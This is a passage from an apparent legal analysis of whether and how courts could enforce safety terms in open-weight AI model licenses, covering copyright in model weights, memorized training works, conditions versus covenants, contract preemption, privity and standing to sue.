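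Japan's copyright statute protects thoughts or sentiments expressed creatively. Numbers that an algorithm produces fit that definition no better than they fit the American rule, and no Japanese court is known to have decided whether the statute protects model weights.

### Copies of other people's works

Courts have said much more about whether weights contain copies of the training works than about whether the developer holds copyright in the weights. These are separate questions. A photocopy of a novel contains the novel, but the photocopier's owner gets no copyright in the photocopy.

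GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models' parameters and that it didn't matter exactly how memorization works. The court also rejected OpenAI's defense under the EU exception for text and data mining. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the exception covered copying to prepare the training data but not training the model itself. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

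On July 31, 2026, the same court went further and ordered Suno, an American company whose model generates music, to stop storing six songs as parameters and to stop offering the model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026). The judgment isn't final.

An English court reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* on November 4, 2025. Getty, which licenses photographs, dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the image model Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that the judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an "article" under the relevant law. But she found that the model did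 not store Getty's pictures and so was not an infringing copy. In December she allowed Getty to appeal. Tobitt (2025) reports Getty's position that an article can be an infringing copy without ever having contained one.

The CJEU could address training in *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian case about news articles and the Gemini chatbot, but it may not. On November 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court, recommended that it reject the two questions about training as inadmissible because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Szpunar nevertheless argued in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that training involves acts of reproduction. The judges are still deliberating and don't have to follow him.

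US courts had not decided whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on when Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026. The Copyright Office says it can. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to ask how easily someone can get a work out of a particular model. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduces nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book with very little prompting, so a court would probably find a copy of the book in the weights. With other books, thousands of attempts produce nothing recognizable. Some works appear only occasionally, after hundreds or thousands of tries, and Lemley and Cooper think the model probably doesn't contain copies of these.

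Their approach could also explain why the Munich and London courts disagreed. The courts considered different models, kinds of work and evidence. ChatGPT output the lyrics in response to simple prompts, whereas the English judge accepted that a single training image had only a limited effect on Stable Diffusion's weights.

### What those copies would do to the developer's claim

If a model contains other people's works, the developer's license can't give a deployer permission to copy them. Every download would make a new copy of each memorized work, so Lemley and Cooper expect developers who publish weights to face larger potential damages than those who keep them private. They think this is bad policy but that it follows from applying the law strictly. A court might still excuse the copies as fair use or as too trivial to matter, particularly if nobody can easily extract them.

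The developer's own copyright, if it had one, would also be narrower. Section 103 of the US Copyright Act protects only what an author adds to earlier material, and it denies protection to any part of the new work that uses that material unlawfully. A court can normally separate these parts, but that may be impossible with a model because researchers can't currently identify which weights hold a memorized book. A deployer sued by the foundation could argue that the foundation had not shown which part of the file was free of infringing material. This argument would mostly fail if the copying was fair use.

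So rulings like the one in Munich give control over weights to songwriters and publishers. They could stop a model's distribution for reasons unrelated to safety, and leave a more dangerous model alone because it memorized less.

A developer could try to use this to its advantage by writing a text and training the model until it memorized the text completely. Anyone who copied the weights would then copy a work that the developer clearly owned, and the developer could attach a license to that work. Henderson and Lemley call the idea technically dubious. They also doubt that a developer would try it, because it would support the argument that authors are making against AI companies. A nonprofit with no such lawsuits to fear might be more willing to try. It would still have to persuade a court that copyright in a planted text should give it control over the entire model. A deployer might also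 be able to remove the text by further training, but only after copying the weights with the text still in them.

### Trade secrets and patents

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It works well for closed models, since protection doesn't depend on whether a human wrote the numbers. It can also bind a third party who acquires a secret knowing that someone stole it. But publishing the weights ends the secret for good, and no license can restore it. A limited release to researchers who promise confidentiality can preserve the secret for a while, though such an arrangement can fail quickly, as the LLaMA leak showed.

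Patents remain enforceable after the method is published, and they bind everyone in the country that granted them. They also cover use, so the owner doesn't have to prove copying. Unlike the GPL, a patent would therefore apply to a company that only ran the method on its own servers.

Model weights are poor candidates for a patent because, as Chambers explains, bare numerical values fall outside the categories of invention that US law recognizes. A system or method that uses a particular model design may qualify, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that merely applying established machine learning methods to a new kind of data isn't patentable. The developer would need a real technical advance and would have to apply in each country where it wanted protection. In most countries, it would have to apply before publishing anything.

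The developer would also have to patent something that the model can't run without, such as a new way of performing its central calculations, and license that method only to deployers who keep the safety filter on. A patent on the filter itself would be nearly useless against the company in the running example, which stops using the invention when it removes the filter. The developer would also have to avoid Apache 2.0, which gives every user a license to the contributors' relevant patents.

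## When can a court enforce a safety term in a license?

Because it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, a foundation enforcing the model safety term would have to prepare for both outcomes. If copyright does cover them, a deployer who breaks certain clauses infringes, and the foundation can seek an injunction and sizable damages if it has the right to sue. Otherwise, it has to rely on contract law, which offers weaker remedies.

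### Conditions and covenants

Even if copyright covers the weights, breaking the license isn't always infringement. A copyright owner who licenses a work can generally sue the licensee for infringement only if the licensee goes beyond what the license permits. Otherwise, the owner can sue only for breach of contract. Courts therefore distinguish conditions, which limit what the license permits, from covenants, which are promises the licensee makes.

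Google's *Contract and Copyright Remedies Available under Open Source Licenses*, a teaching chapter that reprints the main opinions, includes a judge's example of the difference between infringing copyright and breaking a promise. In the example, a license lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but making one copy and reading to the end would only break a promise, because copyright doesn't give the owner control over reading.

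The leading case on free licenses concerned software for programming the chips in model trains, written by a group that Robert Jacobsen ran. The group's license let anyone copy, change and distribute the software "provided that" they marked their changes and met other requirements. Matthew Katzer's company used parts of the software in a competing product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or any description of the changes. The trial judge thought this could only be a breach of contract.

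A federal appeals court disagreed. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, Judge Hochberg (2008) pointed out that the license called its requirements conditions, and that "provided that" normally creates a condition under California law. The requirements also served Jacobsen's economic interests, although he charged nothing, because the notices led users back to his project, where some might help improve it. Stanford CIS (2008), a law center whose lawyers had filed a brief in the case, noted that the interests the court protected "are not always pecuniary".

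Clause 6 of the model safety term is likewise worded as a condition. The explicit wording matters because courts prefer to read an unclear term as a covenant, so that a licensee doesn't lose the whole license over a small breach.

An earlier dispute shows how a duty to preserve a feature can fail this test. Microsoft had licensed Java from Sun Microsystems and agreed to keep its own versions compatible. In *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp.* (2000), the Northern District of California held that the compatibility duties were covenants rather than limits on the license. According to Google's chapter, the judge stressed that the license didn't depend on those duties and that the contract gave Microsoft a chance to fix violations. A safety license that gave careless deployers a month to restore a missing filter would be fairer to them, but it might weaken the foundation's infringement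 claim.

Clear wording may not be enough, as the game company Blizzard found in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a program that played the early levels of *World of Warcraft* for players while they were away. Blizzard's terms banned such programs. Blizzard argued that players who used Glider lost their license, so their computers made an unlicensed copy of the game each time they loaded it. It also argued that MDY was liable for helping them.

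The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected the infringement claim because nothing in Blizzard's terms made the license depend on obeying the ban. The court also required a "nexus between the condition and the licensor's exclusive rights of copyright", which was missing because Glider neither copied nor altered the game.

### Does running a model for a forbidden purpose infringe?

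Copyright includes no general right to control how people use a work. But a computer has to load software into its memory to run it, and the Ninth Circuit has treated that as copying since *MAI v. Peak* in 1993. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled in 2008 that a copy in memory counts only if it lasts for more than a moment, and found that 1.2 seconds was too short. A server that offers a model to customers may keep the weights in memory for weeks, so loading them would probably count as copying under either court's standard.

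The foundation could therefore argue that any misuse of a running model involves copying. Blizzard made essentially the same argument, and the Ninth Circuit objected that it would let a software owner turn "any disfavored conduct" into infringement. Someone planning a cyberattack loads the weights in the same way as someone looking for a recipe, so under *MDY* the ban on cyberattacks is probably a covenant, whatever clause 6 calls it. The duty to report serious harm is probably a covenant too, because it has nothing to do with copying.

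The clauses on testing modified versions and passing on copies have a better chance of being enforced, since they control adaptation and distribution, much as Jacobsen's license did. The testing clause is weaker against someone who only offers access to a modified model over the internet. A court could rule either way on the filter clause. A deployer that edits the licensed software to remove the filter has adapted that software, but if the filter is a separate program and the deployer doesn't start it, the case looks more like Glider. A licensor could strengthen its case by building the filter into the licensed files, although a deployer might then run the weights with other software.

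The *MDY* test is open to criticism. Leaving out an author's name isn't infringement on its own, yet it supported Jacobsen's claim because the defendants were also distributing his code. The Ninth Circuit also suggested an exception for payment, under which a licensee who keeps using a work without paying may infringe, even though payment is not one of copyright's exclusive rights. Infringement is therefore a more plausible claim for licensors protecting their revenue, as Moonshot does, than for those trying to prevent cyberattacks.

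Even the payment exception is unreliable. In *Against Copyright Customization*, Rub (2022) studied 46 opinions that applied the *MDY* test and found no clear rule. The decisions on unpaid fees were almost evenly split, with slightly more than half holding that the licensor couldn't sue for infringement. Rub concludes that the result often depends on which judge hears the case.

He also finds that the Second Circuit's recent decisions directly conflict with the Ninth Circuit's approach. In *Sohm v. Scholastic*, quoted by the legal blog Property, intangible (2020), the Second Circuit explained that if a licensee fails to satisfy a condition, the rights that depend on it "have not been effectively licensed". The quoted passage doesn't mention a nexus. A foundation might therefore do better with clause 6 in New York, but it would have to prove that the licensee had exceeded its license. The photographer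 in *Sohm* objected to this burden, as Sullivan (2020) recounts in the court's opinion, but Second Circuit precedent puts it on the copyright owner when both sides agree that a license exists.

A deployer could also claim the section 117 defense, which protects people who own their copy of a program. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that users are licensees rather than owners if the company says it is granting a license, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable limits on use. The safety term would probably meet the first and last requirements. It is doubtful that it would meet the transfer requirement, because an open-weight license encourages sharing copies, although Blizzard, like clause 5, required new recipients to accept its terms.

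Rub rejects the *Vernor* test altogether. He argues that a company can license its copyright but not a physical copy, and that people who download software already own the hard drive where it is stored. If a court agreed and also treated weights as a program, deployers could run the model without a license. The foundation's infringement claims would cover little beyond adaptation and distribution.

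Terminating the license might let the foundation avoid the nexus problem. In *Graham v. James* (1998), the Second Circuit explained that a breach doesn't automatically end a license, but a serious one can entitle the owner to end it, and later use may then infringe. The foundation could terminate an attacker's license and treat any further loading of the weights as unlicensed copying. The model safety term has no termination clause, so a licensor would be wise to add one. But a court skeptical of Blizzard's argument might be skeptical of this one too, and termination would do nothing about an attack that had already happened.

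### What each claim is worth

Contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If a deployer gets a model for free and turns off its safety filter, the licensor has lost no revenue. The victims of an attack may lose millions, but that isn't the licensor's loss.

Rub describes a case where the choice between a contract claim and a copyright claim makes a similar difference. In 2020 Goldman Sachs released a free font under a license that forbade people to use it to disparage the bank, a clause the bank later dropped. As a contract term, the clause was almost worthless because the bank would have struggled to prove any loss. If disparaging the bank had counted as copyright infringement, the bank could have sought an injunction and up to $150,000 in damages.

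A copyright owner can recover its actual losses plus the infringer's profits from the infringement, or choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. The court can also impound copies and order the infringer to pay the owner's legal fees. The maximum statutory award is $150,000 per work, regardless of the number of copies or users. A company that served ten million people from one unfiltered model would therefore normally face one award, which a large business could easily afford. The foundation might recover more by claiming the company's profits, if it could show which of them came from the infringement.

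The foundation would usually care more about stopping the deployer. Hochberg recognized that damages for breaking a free license are speculative and that its terms might mean little without injunctions. At the time, the Ninth Circuit presumed that a copyright owner who was likely to win would also suffer irreparable harm, which made an early injunction much easier to get. Supreme Court decisions in 2006 and 2008 undermined that presumption, and courts now require evidence of the harm.

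When Jacobsen's case returned to the trial court, the judge again refused a preliminary injunction, this time because Jacobsen hadn't shown that he was suffering real harm. He appealed, and the Software Freedom Law Center argued in a supporting brief that license violations harm the public interest and the relationship between developers and users. A safety foundation could make a stronger case about the public interest. But the test for a preliminary injunction also requires likely harm to the plaintiff, and a cyberattack mainly harms other people.

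A court can also grant an injunction for breach of contract if money would be an inadequate remedy. The near absence of damages for a free model might help the foundation show this. A judge could easily order a deployer to turn a filter back on, but an order to monitor users properly would be harder to supervise.

Owners of US works also generally can't sue for copyright infringement until the Copyright Office has acted on an application to register the work, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2019. The Office insists on human authorship, so it might well refuse to register model weights. If it did, the developer could still sue and ask the court to overrule the Office.

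To get statutory damages or legal fees, an owner must usually have registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. If the Copyright Office refuses an application and a court later decides it was acceptable, the registration counts from the date the Office received the completed application. A licensor that wanted to keep these remedies available would therefore have to apply promptly for each model it released, even if it expected a refusal. Owners of most foreign works can sue without registering, but the rule on statutory damages still applies to them, so Moonshot would have to register to claim those damages.

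### When a download forms a contract

If copyright doesn't cover the weights, the foundation first has to show that the deployer agreed to the term. Courts usually enforce an agreement when the user had to click to accept it. They generally don't enforce terms that merely appear somewhere on a website. Some pages have a button and a nearby notice that using the service means accepting the terms. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Ninth Circuit puts these "somewhere in the middle".

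AI companies can easily meet this standard on their own sites. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found terms attached to all 86 AI tools it surveyed. US courts treat such terms as contracts even though hardly anyone reads them. An earlier study cited in the paper found that 0.2% of internet users in a large sample opened the terms.

Most of the companies in the survey reserved the right to change their terms at any time. Hosted services can change terms fairly easily because users keep coming back and can be required to accept the new version, but a deployer who has downloaded the weights never has to return. The mandatory update clause that Vendrov and Kozak proposed would be hard to enforce as a contract, because the foundation might have to show that each deployer had agreed in advance to unknown duties, or at least received notice of them.

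People can also get access to a model without being shown any terms. Henderson and Lemley found a public page for using a Stable Diffusion model that didn't display any. They also cite a 2024 ruling against Meta, which had sued the data company Bright Data for collecting posts from Facebook and Instagram. The court found no breach because anyone could see the posts without logging in or having an account subject to Meta's terms.

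Someone who plainly knew the terms is easier to bind. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit enforced a website's terms against a company that had seen them repeatedly and kept taking data. But the foundation couldn't bind everyone who has a copy just by writing to them, because a contract requires something in exchange for a promise, and these deployers already have the weights.

### Does copyright law displace the contract?

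Even if a contract is valid, federal copyright law can preempt, or override, a claim to enforce it, because contract law is state law. Section 301 of the Copyright Act expressly preempts state rights that are equivalent to copyright. Courts can also reject a state-law claim that section 301 doesn't cover if the claim conflicts with the purposes of the Act.

The most helpful case for the foundation is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD compiled a database from thousands of telephone directories and sold it to consumers for noncommercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online. The Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings but enforced the license anyway. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that a copyright binds everyone while a contract binds only its parties, so the two rights aren't equivalent. Many courts have followed him, and under this approach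 copyright law would rarely displace a safety term.

The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and it accused Google of copying the transcriptions into search results. Genius didn't own the copyright in the songs, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The court held that section 301 displaced the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which is what copyright does. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

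In the third important case, *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the court based its ruling on the purposes of the Act. X had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts from its social network. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that X was trying to build a private copyright system. X's users owned their posts and had given X only a nonexclusive license, so X had no right to exclude others. Its terms would also have removed the public's right of fair use and restricted material that Congress had left free, such as usernames and likes. In November 2024 Alsup let X proceed with a revised trespass claim alleging that the data collection had caused server failures. A claim may have a better chance if it concerns real damage separate from the copying.

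These decisions leave the law divided by region. In their 2025 survey, Henderson and Lemley counted the Second, Sixth and perhaps Ninth Circuits among the courts that reject *ProCD*'s approach. A foundation can't avoid preemption simply by conceding that copyright doesn't protect the weights, because courts often preempt claims over uncopyrightable material too. Otherwise a private contract could recreate control that copyright law does not grant.

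The foundation could argue that weights fall outside copyright's subject matter. The Eleventh Circuit accepted a similar argument about ideas in 2004, holding that copyright law didn't displace a claim over them. Henderson and Lemley think that decision was wrong and hope other courts will ignore it. They also acknowledge that no case has directly decided whether a machine-produced literary work falls within copyright's subject matter for this purpose.

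Safety terms probably have a better chance of being enforced than most AI license terms. A ban on using a model's output to train a competitor is much like the control over copying that Genius wanted. It may also break antitrust law or offend public policy, and it looks hypocritical when the company trained its own model on other people's work. By contrast, a ban on impersonating people protects their privacy, and a ban on writing malicious code protects public safety. Henderson and Lemley think courts may see these purposes as an extra element that makes the claim different from a copyright claim. They compare these bans to privacy laws, which Alsup said copyright shouldn't displace.

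They don't think courts would enforce every safety term. Courts would look more closely at vague restrictions and at those that are really about copying, such as Midjourney's former threat to collect money from users who infringed someone else's copyright. A judge who followed Alsup's reasoning might also reject a narrow safety term if it seemed to give the developer private control over material that should be free to use.

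Contract law would therefore favor almost the opposite clauses from copyright law. The ban on cyberattacks is a weak basis for an infringement claim because it has little to do with copying, which also makes it the clause most likely to survive preemption. The rule on passing on copies is a strong condition if copyright covers the weights. If it does not, the rule would restrict the distribution of uncopyrightable material, as Genius's terms did. A careful licensor would include both kinds of clause and provide that each stands even if a court strikes down the other.

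Who brings the case could also matter. Henderson and Lemley expect AI companies to hesitate to sue, because enforcing their own terms would make it easier for websites to enforce terms against the collection of training data. A foundation that trains no models would not have this conflict of interest, although the licensor that chose it to enforce the license might.

### People who never agreed

Suppose the modifier in the running example accepted the license, removed the filter and then uploaded the model without its terms. If copyright covers the weights, the company that serves customers with that version is in a worse position than someone who accepted the terms. It has no license unless it can rely on the original one, which it could do only by meeting the conditions. The *MDY* nexus test wouldn't help the company, because that test concerns breaches by licensees. An honest belief that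 the upload was free to use might reduce the damages but isn't a defense.

The modifier would be liable too. Section 1202 of the Copyright Act bars people from knowingly removing information about a work's license terms if they have reason to know that this will help others infringe. Damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

If copyright doesn't protect the model, a company that never agreed to the license is not liable for infringement or breach of contract. Lawyers say such a company lacks privity, meaning a contractual relationship with the licensor. Henderson and Lemley regard this as a particular problem for open-weight licenses because they are meant to let people share the model.

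Sellers have long tried to impose restrictions that bind later owners of their goods. Rub notes that English courts were discussing such attempts by the fifteenth century. Courts have occasionally enforced terms against later users of a particular object or piece of software, but they generally dislike restrictions on things the seller no longer owns. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, the licensor owns nothing in the company's copy that a restriction could attach to.

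A notice in the model's files probably wouldn't make a safety term enforceable. Universal Music sent promotional CDs to disc jockeys with a label saying that accepting the disc meant agreeing to its terms, including a ban on resale. Troy Augusto bought some and resold them. National Law Review's *Recent Cases Should Make Software Licensors Review Their Distribution Methods* explains that the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the label as a license because there had been no agreement. A license file that comes with the weights has much the same weakness, at least if people can download the weights without accepting it.

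The foundation could still sue the modifier for breaking the rule on passing on copies. A court might order the upload taken down, but the company and everyone else who had downloaded it would keep their copies. The modifier may also be an individual with no money, or someone known only by a username.

Another possible claim is interference with contract, which covers people who knowingly cause others to break their agreements. Blizzard brought this claim against MDY, and the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law didn't displace it and sent it back for trial. The claim would suit a case against someone who sells deployers bound by the safety term a tool for removing the filter. It works less well against the modifier in this example, because the company that downloaded the altered model had no contract to break.

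Computer-crime law doesn't help either. Henderson and Lemley consider a very similar example, in which users remove a filter for explicit images from a downloaded model. They conclude that this wouldn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, because the users already have lawful access to the whole model. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical locks, is also unpromising. It protects copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office has taken the position that getting around a model's safeguards doesn't count as bypassing a lock.

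| Are the weights protected by copyright? | How the deployer got them | Claim against the deployer | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | From the licensor, after accepting the term | Infringement for breaking the rules on testing and passing on copies, and perhaps the filter rule. Breach of contract for failing to report harm or taking part in a cyberattack. | The *MDY* nexus test, the registration rules, and very low damages for the contract claims |
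| Yes | From a re-uploader, without accepting the term | Infringement for copying without a license, whatever the model is used for | The registration rules, and lower damages if the deployer acted innocently |
| No | From the licensor, after accepting the term | Breach of contract, with the best prospects for the ban on cyberattacks | Preemption in some circuits, and little remedy beyond a possible injunction |
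| No | From a re-uploader, without accepting the term | Usually none. The foundation may have a contract claim against the re-uploader. | Privity |

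## Who has the right to sue a deployer?

The licensor initially holds any claims against a deployer for copyright infringement or breach of contract. To bring these claims, a foundation needs standing, which is the legal right to bring a particular claim. It could get standing by owning part of the copyright, showing that the license was meant to benefit it, or relying on a clause that names it as an enforcer. Only ownership would let it sue for infringement, but ownership also requires the licensor to give up the most.

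### Owning the copyright

Section 501(b) of the Copyright Act, quoted on the legal blog Copyhype, lets the "legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right" in a work sue. An owner can grant exclusive rights, such as copying and distribution, separately. A publisher with an exclusive license to distribute a novel can therefore sue people who distribute it without permission, even though the novelist keeps the copyright.

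The right to sue isn't an exclusive right, so a copyright owner can't transfer it alone. Nancey Silvers wrote the script for *The Other Woman* as work for hire, so the production company owned the copyright. After Sony released the film *Stepmom*, the company assigned Silvers its claims against Sony but kept the copyright. In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures Entertainment, Inc.* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held, over two dissenting opinions, that she couldn't sue.

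A company called Righthaven tried to get around this rule. Stephens Media, which owned the *Las Vegas Review-Journal*, assigned it the copyrights to articles from the newspaper, and Righthaven sued people who had posted them online. But a second agreement left Stephens Media with an exclusive license and control over the articles. According to Midpage's *Righthaven LLC v. Wayne Hoehn* (2013), Righthaven also had to share any money it recovered and return the copyrights if it didn't pursue a settlement. The Ninth Circuit threw out the suits. The judges wrote that "merely calling someone a copyright owner does not make it so", according to *Righthaven LLC v. Hoehn* (2013), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The companies had rewritten their agreement after suing, but too late to save the cases.

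The rule would apply to a safety foundation even though its motives would be better than Righthaven's. That is a serious problem for CAITE, the proposal in which one trusted body holds the enforcement rights under many developers' licenses. If the developers transferred only those rights, the body couldn't bring an infringement claim in the Ninth Circuit.

Two cases about photo agencies give a better idea of what a licensor would have to transfer. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit let the agency Minden Pictures sue because photographers had given it an exclusive right to authorize others to use their pictures. In *DRK Photo v. McGraw-Hill*, the same court ruled that an agency with nonexclusive agreements could not sue. If a developer could still license the same weights to others, its foundation would be in DRK's position. Moonshot, for example, would have to stop negotiating its own deals with cloud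 companies, or at least get the foundation's approval for them.

The cleanest arrangement is for the developer to assign the whole copyright and take back a license to use and sell the model. The Free Software Foundation has long done something similar for many GNU programs, asking contributors to assign their copyrights and licensing their work back to them. As a result, one organization can sue over the entire program without first finding everyone who worked on it, and a defendant can't argue that the plaintiff owns only a few lines. But those contributors are mostly programmers who never planned to sell their work. A company that has spent a fortune training a model and has to answer to investors is much less likely to assign its copyright. The arrangement also fails if copyright doesn't cover model weights, because the developer would have no copyright in them to assign.

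### Proving which part is yours

Most Linux developers keep their own copyrights, so ownership of the program is scattered among thousands of people and companies. Christoph Hellwig, one of those developers, sued the software company VMware in Hamburg. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free-software projects, funded the lawsuit. VMware's product ESXi combined a proprietary core with a module called vmklinux, which contained Linux code. VMware had published the module's source code but not the core's. Hellwig argued that the two together were a new version of Linux, so the GPL required VMware to publish both.

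The court dismissed the case in 2016 without reaching that argument. Edge (2016), in *GPL compliance suit against VMware dismissed*, explains that Hellwig first had to prove which parts of Linux he had changed and how, that the changes were substantial enough for copyright, and that VMware had used them. He submitted Linux's public change history, a disc with all of its source code, and the output of a tool that shows who last edited each line. This would have convinced a programmer, but the judges replied that neither they nor VMware had to search an entire program for code that might be Hellwig's. Even two files in VMware's own module that carried his copyright notice did not satisfy them.

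Hellwig was more specific about his work on the part of Linux that handles storage devices. VMware also disputed this claim, arguing that only eight functions could be traced to him and that one of those was switched off. It said more than half the lines in the other seven were ones that someone else had written or that Hellwig had only modified or moved.

A higher court dismissed Hellwig's appeal in February 2019 on the same grounds, as Giedrimaite (2019) reports in *Hellwig and VMware go in peace (for now)*. Hellwig (2019) called the court's requirements "extraordinarily high" and warned that individual developers would struggle to go to court alone. He still got much of what he wanted, because VMware was already planning to remove the Linux code, though VMware (2019) said this was "for reasons unrelated to the litigation".

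Someone who had fine-tuned a popular model would probably have an even harder time than Hellwig. Each line of Linux has a recorded author, but fine-tuning typically changes many weights by small amounts, and the next person's training changes them again. Some community models are merges, which average the weights of several others. The third person in a chain of modifiers would have to show what remained of their changes, and then that a human had authored them. This would be easier for someone who had published their changes as a separate file, at least until someone blended that file into the model.

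The original developer is in a much better position, because it can compare its published weights with the deployer's and show that most of them have barely changed. A foundation should therefore get its rights from the developer of the base model rather than from modifiers. If several organizations own a model jointly, the foundation would need all of them to agree. In *Tresona v. Burbank High School* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that an exclusive license from only some of a work's owners doesn't give the licensee standing.

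### Suing as someone the license benefits

Contract law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a promise. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Updated Motion for Summary Adjudication in Historic Vizio Case* (2025) gives the example of a carpenter who wants to help her niece through college, so she has a customer agree to pay the niece directly. If the customer doesn't pay, the niece can sue, although she never signed anything. Lawyers call the niece a third-party beneficiary.

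The Conservancy has spent five years trying to establish that people who buy a device are third-party beneficiaries of the GPL. In 2018 it bought a Vizio smart TV and found that it ran Linux and other programs under version 2 of the GPL and a related license. The Conservancy asked for the source code and considered Vizio's responses inadequate. In October 2021 it sued in a California state court as a customer, without relying on any copyright, and asked for the code instead of money. *SFC v Vizio Complaint* (2021), a lawyer's commentary, notes that the Conservancy presented the GPL as an ordinary contract in which Vizio got permission to use the software and promised in return to share the source code.

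Vizio moved the case to federal court, arguing that this was really a copyright claim. If Vizio had been right, the Conservancy would have lost, because it was not suing as a copyright owner. The federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court.

Vizio tried the same argument in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2023), and Judge Sandy Leal of the Orange County Superior Court rejected it that December. Copyright gives nobody a right to receive source code, so Leal concluded that the promise to supply it was an "extra element" that lets a contract claim survive preemption. Two federal trial courts had already reached similar conclusions about the GPL. This reasoning would help a safety foundation, since copyright doesn't require anyone to run a filter or report an incident either. But a trial judge's rulings don't bind other courts, and a federal court in New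 York would have to follow the Second Circuit's less generous approach in the Genius case.

Leal then considered whether the Conservancy was a beneficiary under the test California's Supreme Court set out in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). The outsider must actually benefit from the contract, providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the parties, and letting the outsider sue must fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Vizio disputed only the last requirement. It argued that the copyright holders could sue for themselves, and that a ruling for the Conservancy could lead to tens of thousands of lawsuits. Leal answered that copyright holders have no economic reason to sue, because they would pay all the costs and get no real benefit. Leal seemed sympathetic to the Conservancy but decided only that the question needed a trial.

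In the Orange County Superior Court's March 2024 order in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc*, Leal denied the Conservancy's request to decide the question in its favor without a trial, holding that two earlier statements left the intent behind the license in doubt. Vizio had cited a web page where the Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, said that enforcement was up to copyright holders and people to whom they had assigned their rights. The Conservancy's own president had made a similar statement in 2012. The Foundation later gave testimony supporting the Conservancy, but it did not resolve the doubt.

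In December 2025 Vizio won a narrower point in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc*, in Orange County Superior Court. Leal ruled that the licenses didn't require Vizio to let customers install modified software on their TVs while keeping the TVs working properly. The GPL's definition of source code includes "the scripts used to control compilation and installation", but Leal read this as requiring only that people be able to obtain the code, change it and use it elsewhere. Leal observed that the drafters could easily have added a reinstallation duty if they had wanted one. (Version 3 of the GPL has one for many consumer devices.) The Conservancy says it never claimed that the TVs had to keep working after such changes.

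The ruling matters to anyone drafting a safety license because a clause that requires deployers to "include" a filter might not require them to turn it on. Judges are reluctant to add duties that a contract doesn't mention, and a general statement in the preamble that the license exists to prevent harm probably wouldn't change their minds.

The Conservancy also argued, more simply, that it had a direct contract with Vizio. A menu on the TV offered the source code to anyone who asked, and the Conservancy said one of its own employees had accepted the offer through customer support. Leal agreed in a tentative ruling in early December 2025. But in the final ruling, in February 2026, Leal found disputes about who had made the request and when, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026). Leal sent both the direct contract and the beneficiary question to trial.

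The trial was first set for January 2026 but was postponed for an older case, and the next date, in August, also passed without a trial. In early December 2026, the Software Freedom Conservancy's page on the case still listed it as ongoing, with a trial due in "late 2026". So after five years, no court has decided whether the Conservancy is a beneficiary with a right to sue.

### Who would a safety term benefit?

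A win for the Conservancy might not help a safety foundation much. The GPL's text requires distributors to offer source code to the people who receive a program, and the Conservancy had bought a TV that contained GPL-licensed software. A safety filter mostly protects people who never receive the model, such as hospital patients whose records someone might steal using the model.

Courts are wary of letting the public at large enforce a contract. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies had promised the federal government that they would hire and train unemployed people in a poor part of Los Angeles, but allegedly didn't. The people who had missed out on the jobs sued, and the California Supreme Court ruled that they couldn't enforce the contracts, even though the program was meant to help them. A court could likewise rule that people who are slightly safer because a deployer runs a filter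 can't enforce the license. It could also find that a deployer who downloaded a free model didn't reasonably expect that any stranger could sue.

Leal's point about incentives does carry over well. A developer that sues over a missing filter pays for the lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. But this supports letting someone other than the licensor sue more than it supports letting everyone sue.

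The most likely beneficiaries are people to whom a clause promises something specific. Someone who lost a welfare payment because of an automated decision, without an explanation or an appeal, could argue fairly convincingly that the license clause on such decisions was written for people like her. The victim of a cyberattack could make a similar argument about clause 4 of the model safety term, but only after the attack. The lawsuit would then serve the same purpose as an ordinary claim for damages, whereas a regulator is supposed to intervene before the attack.

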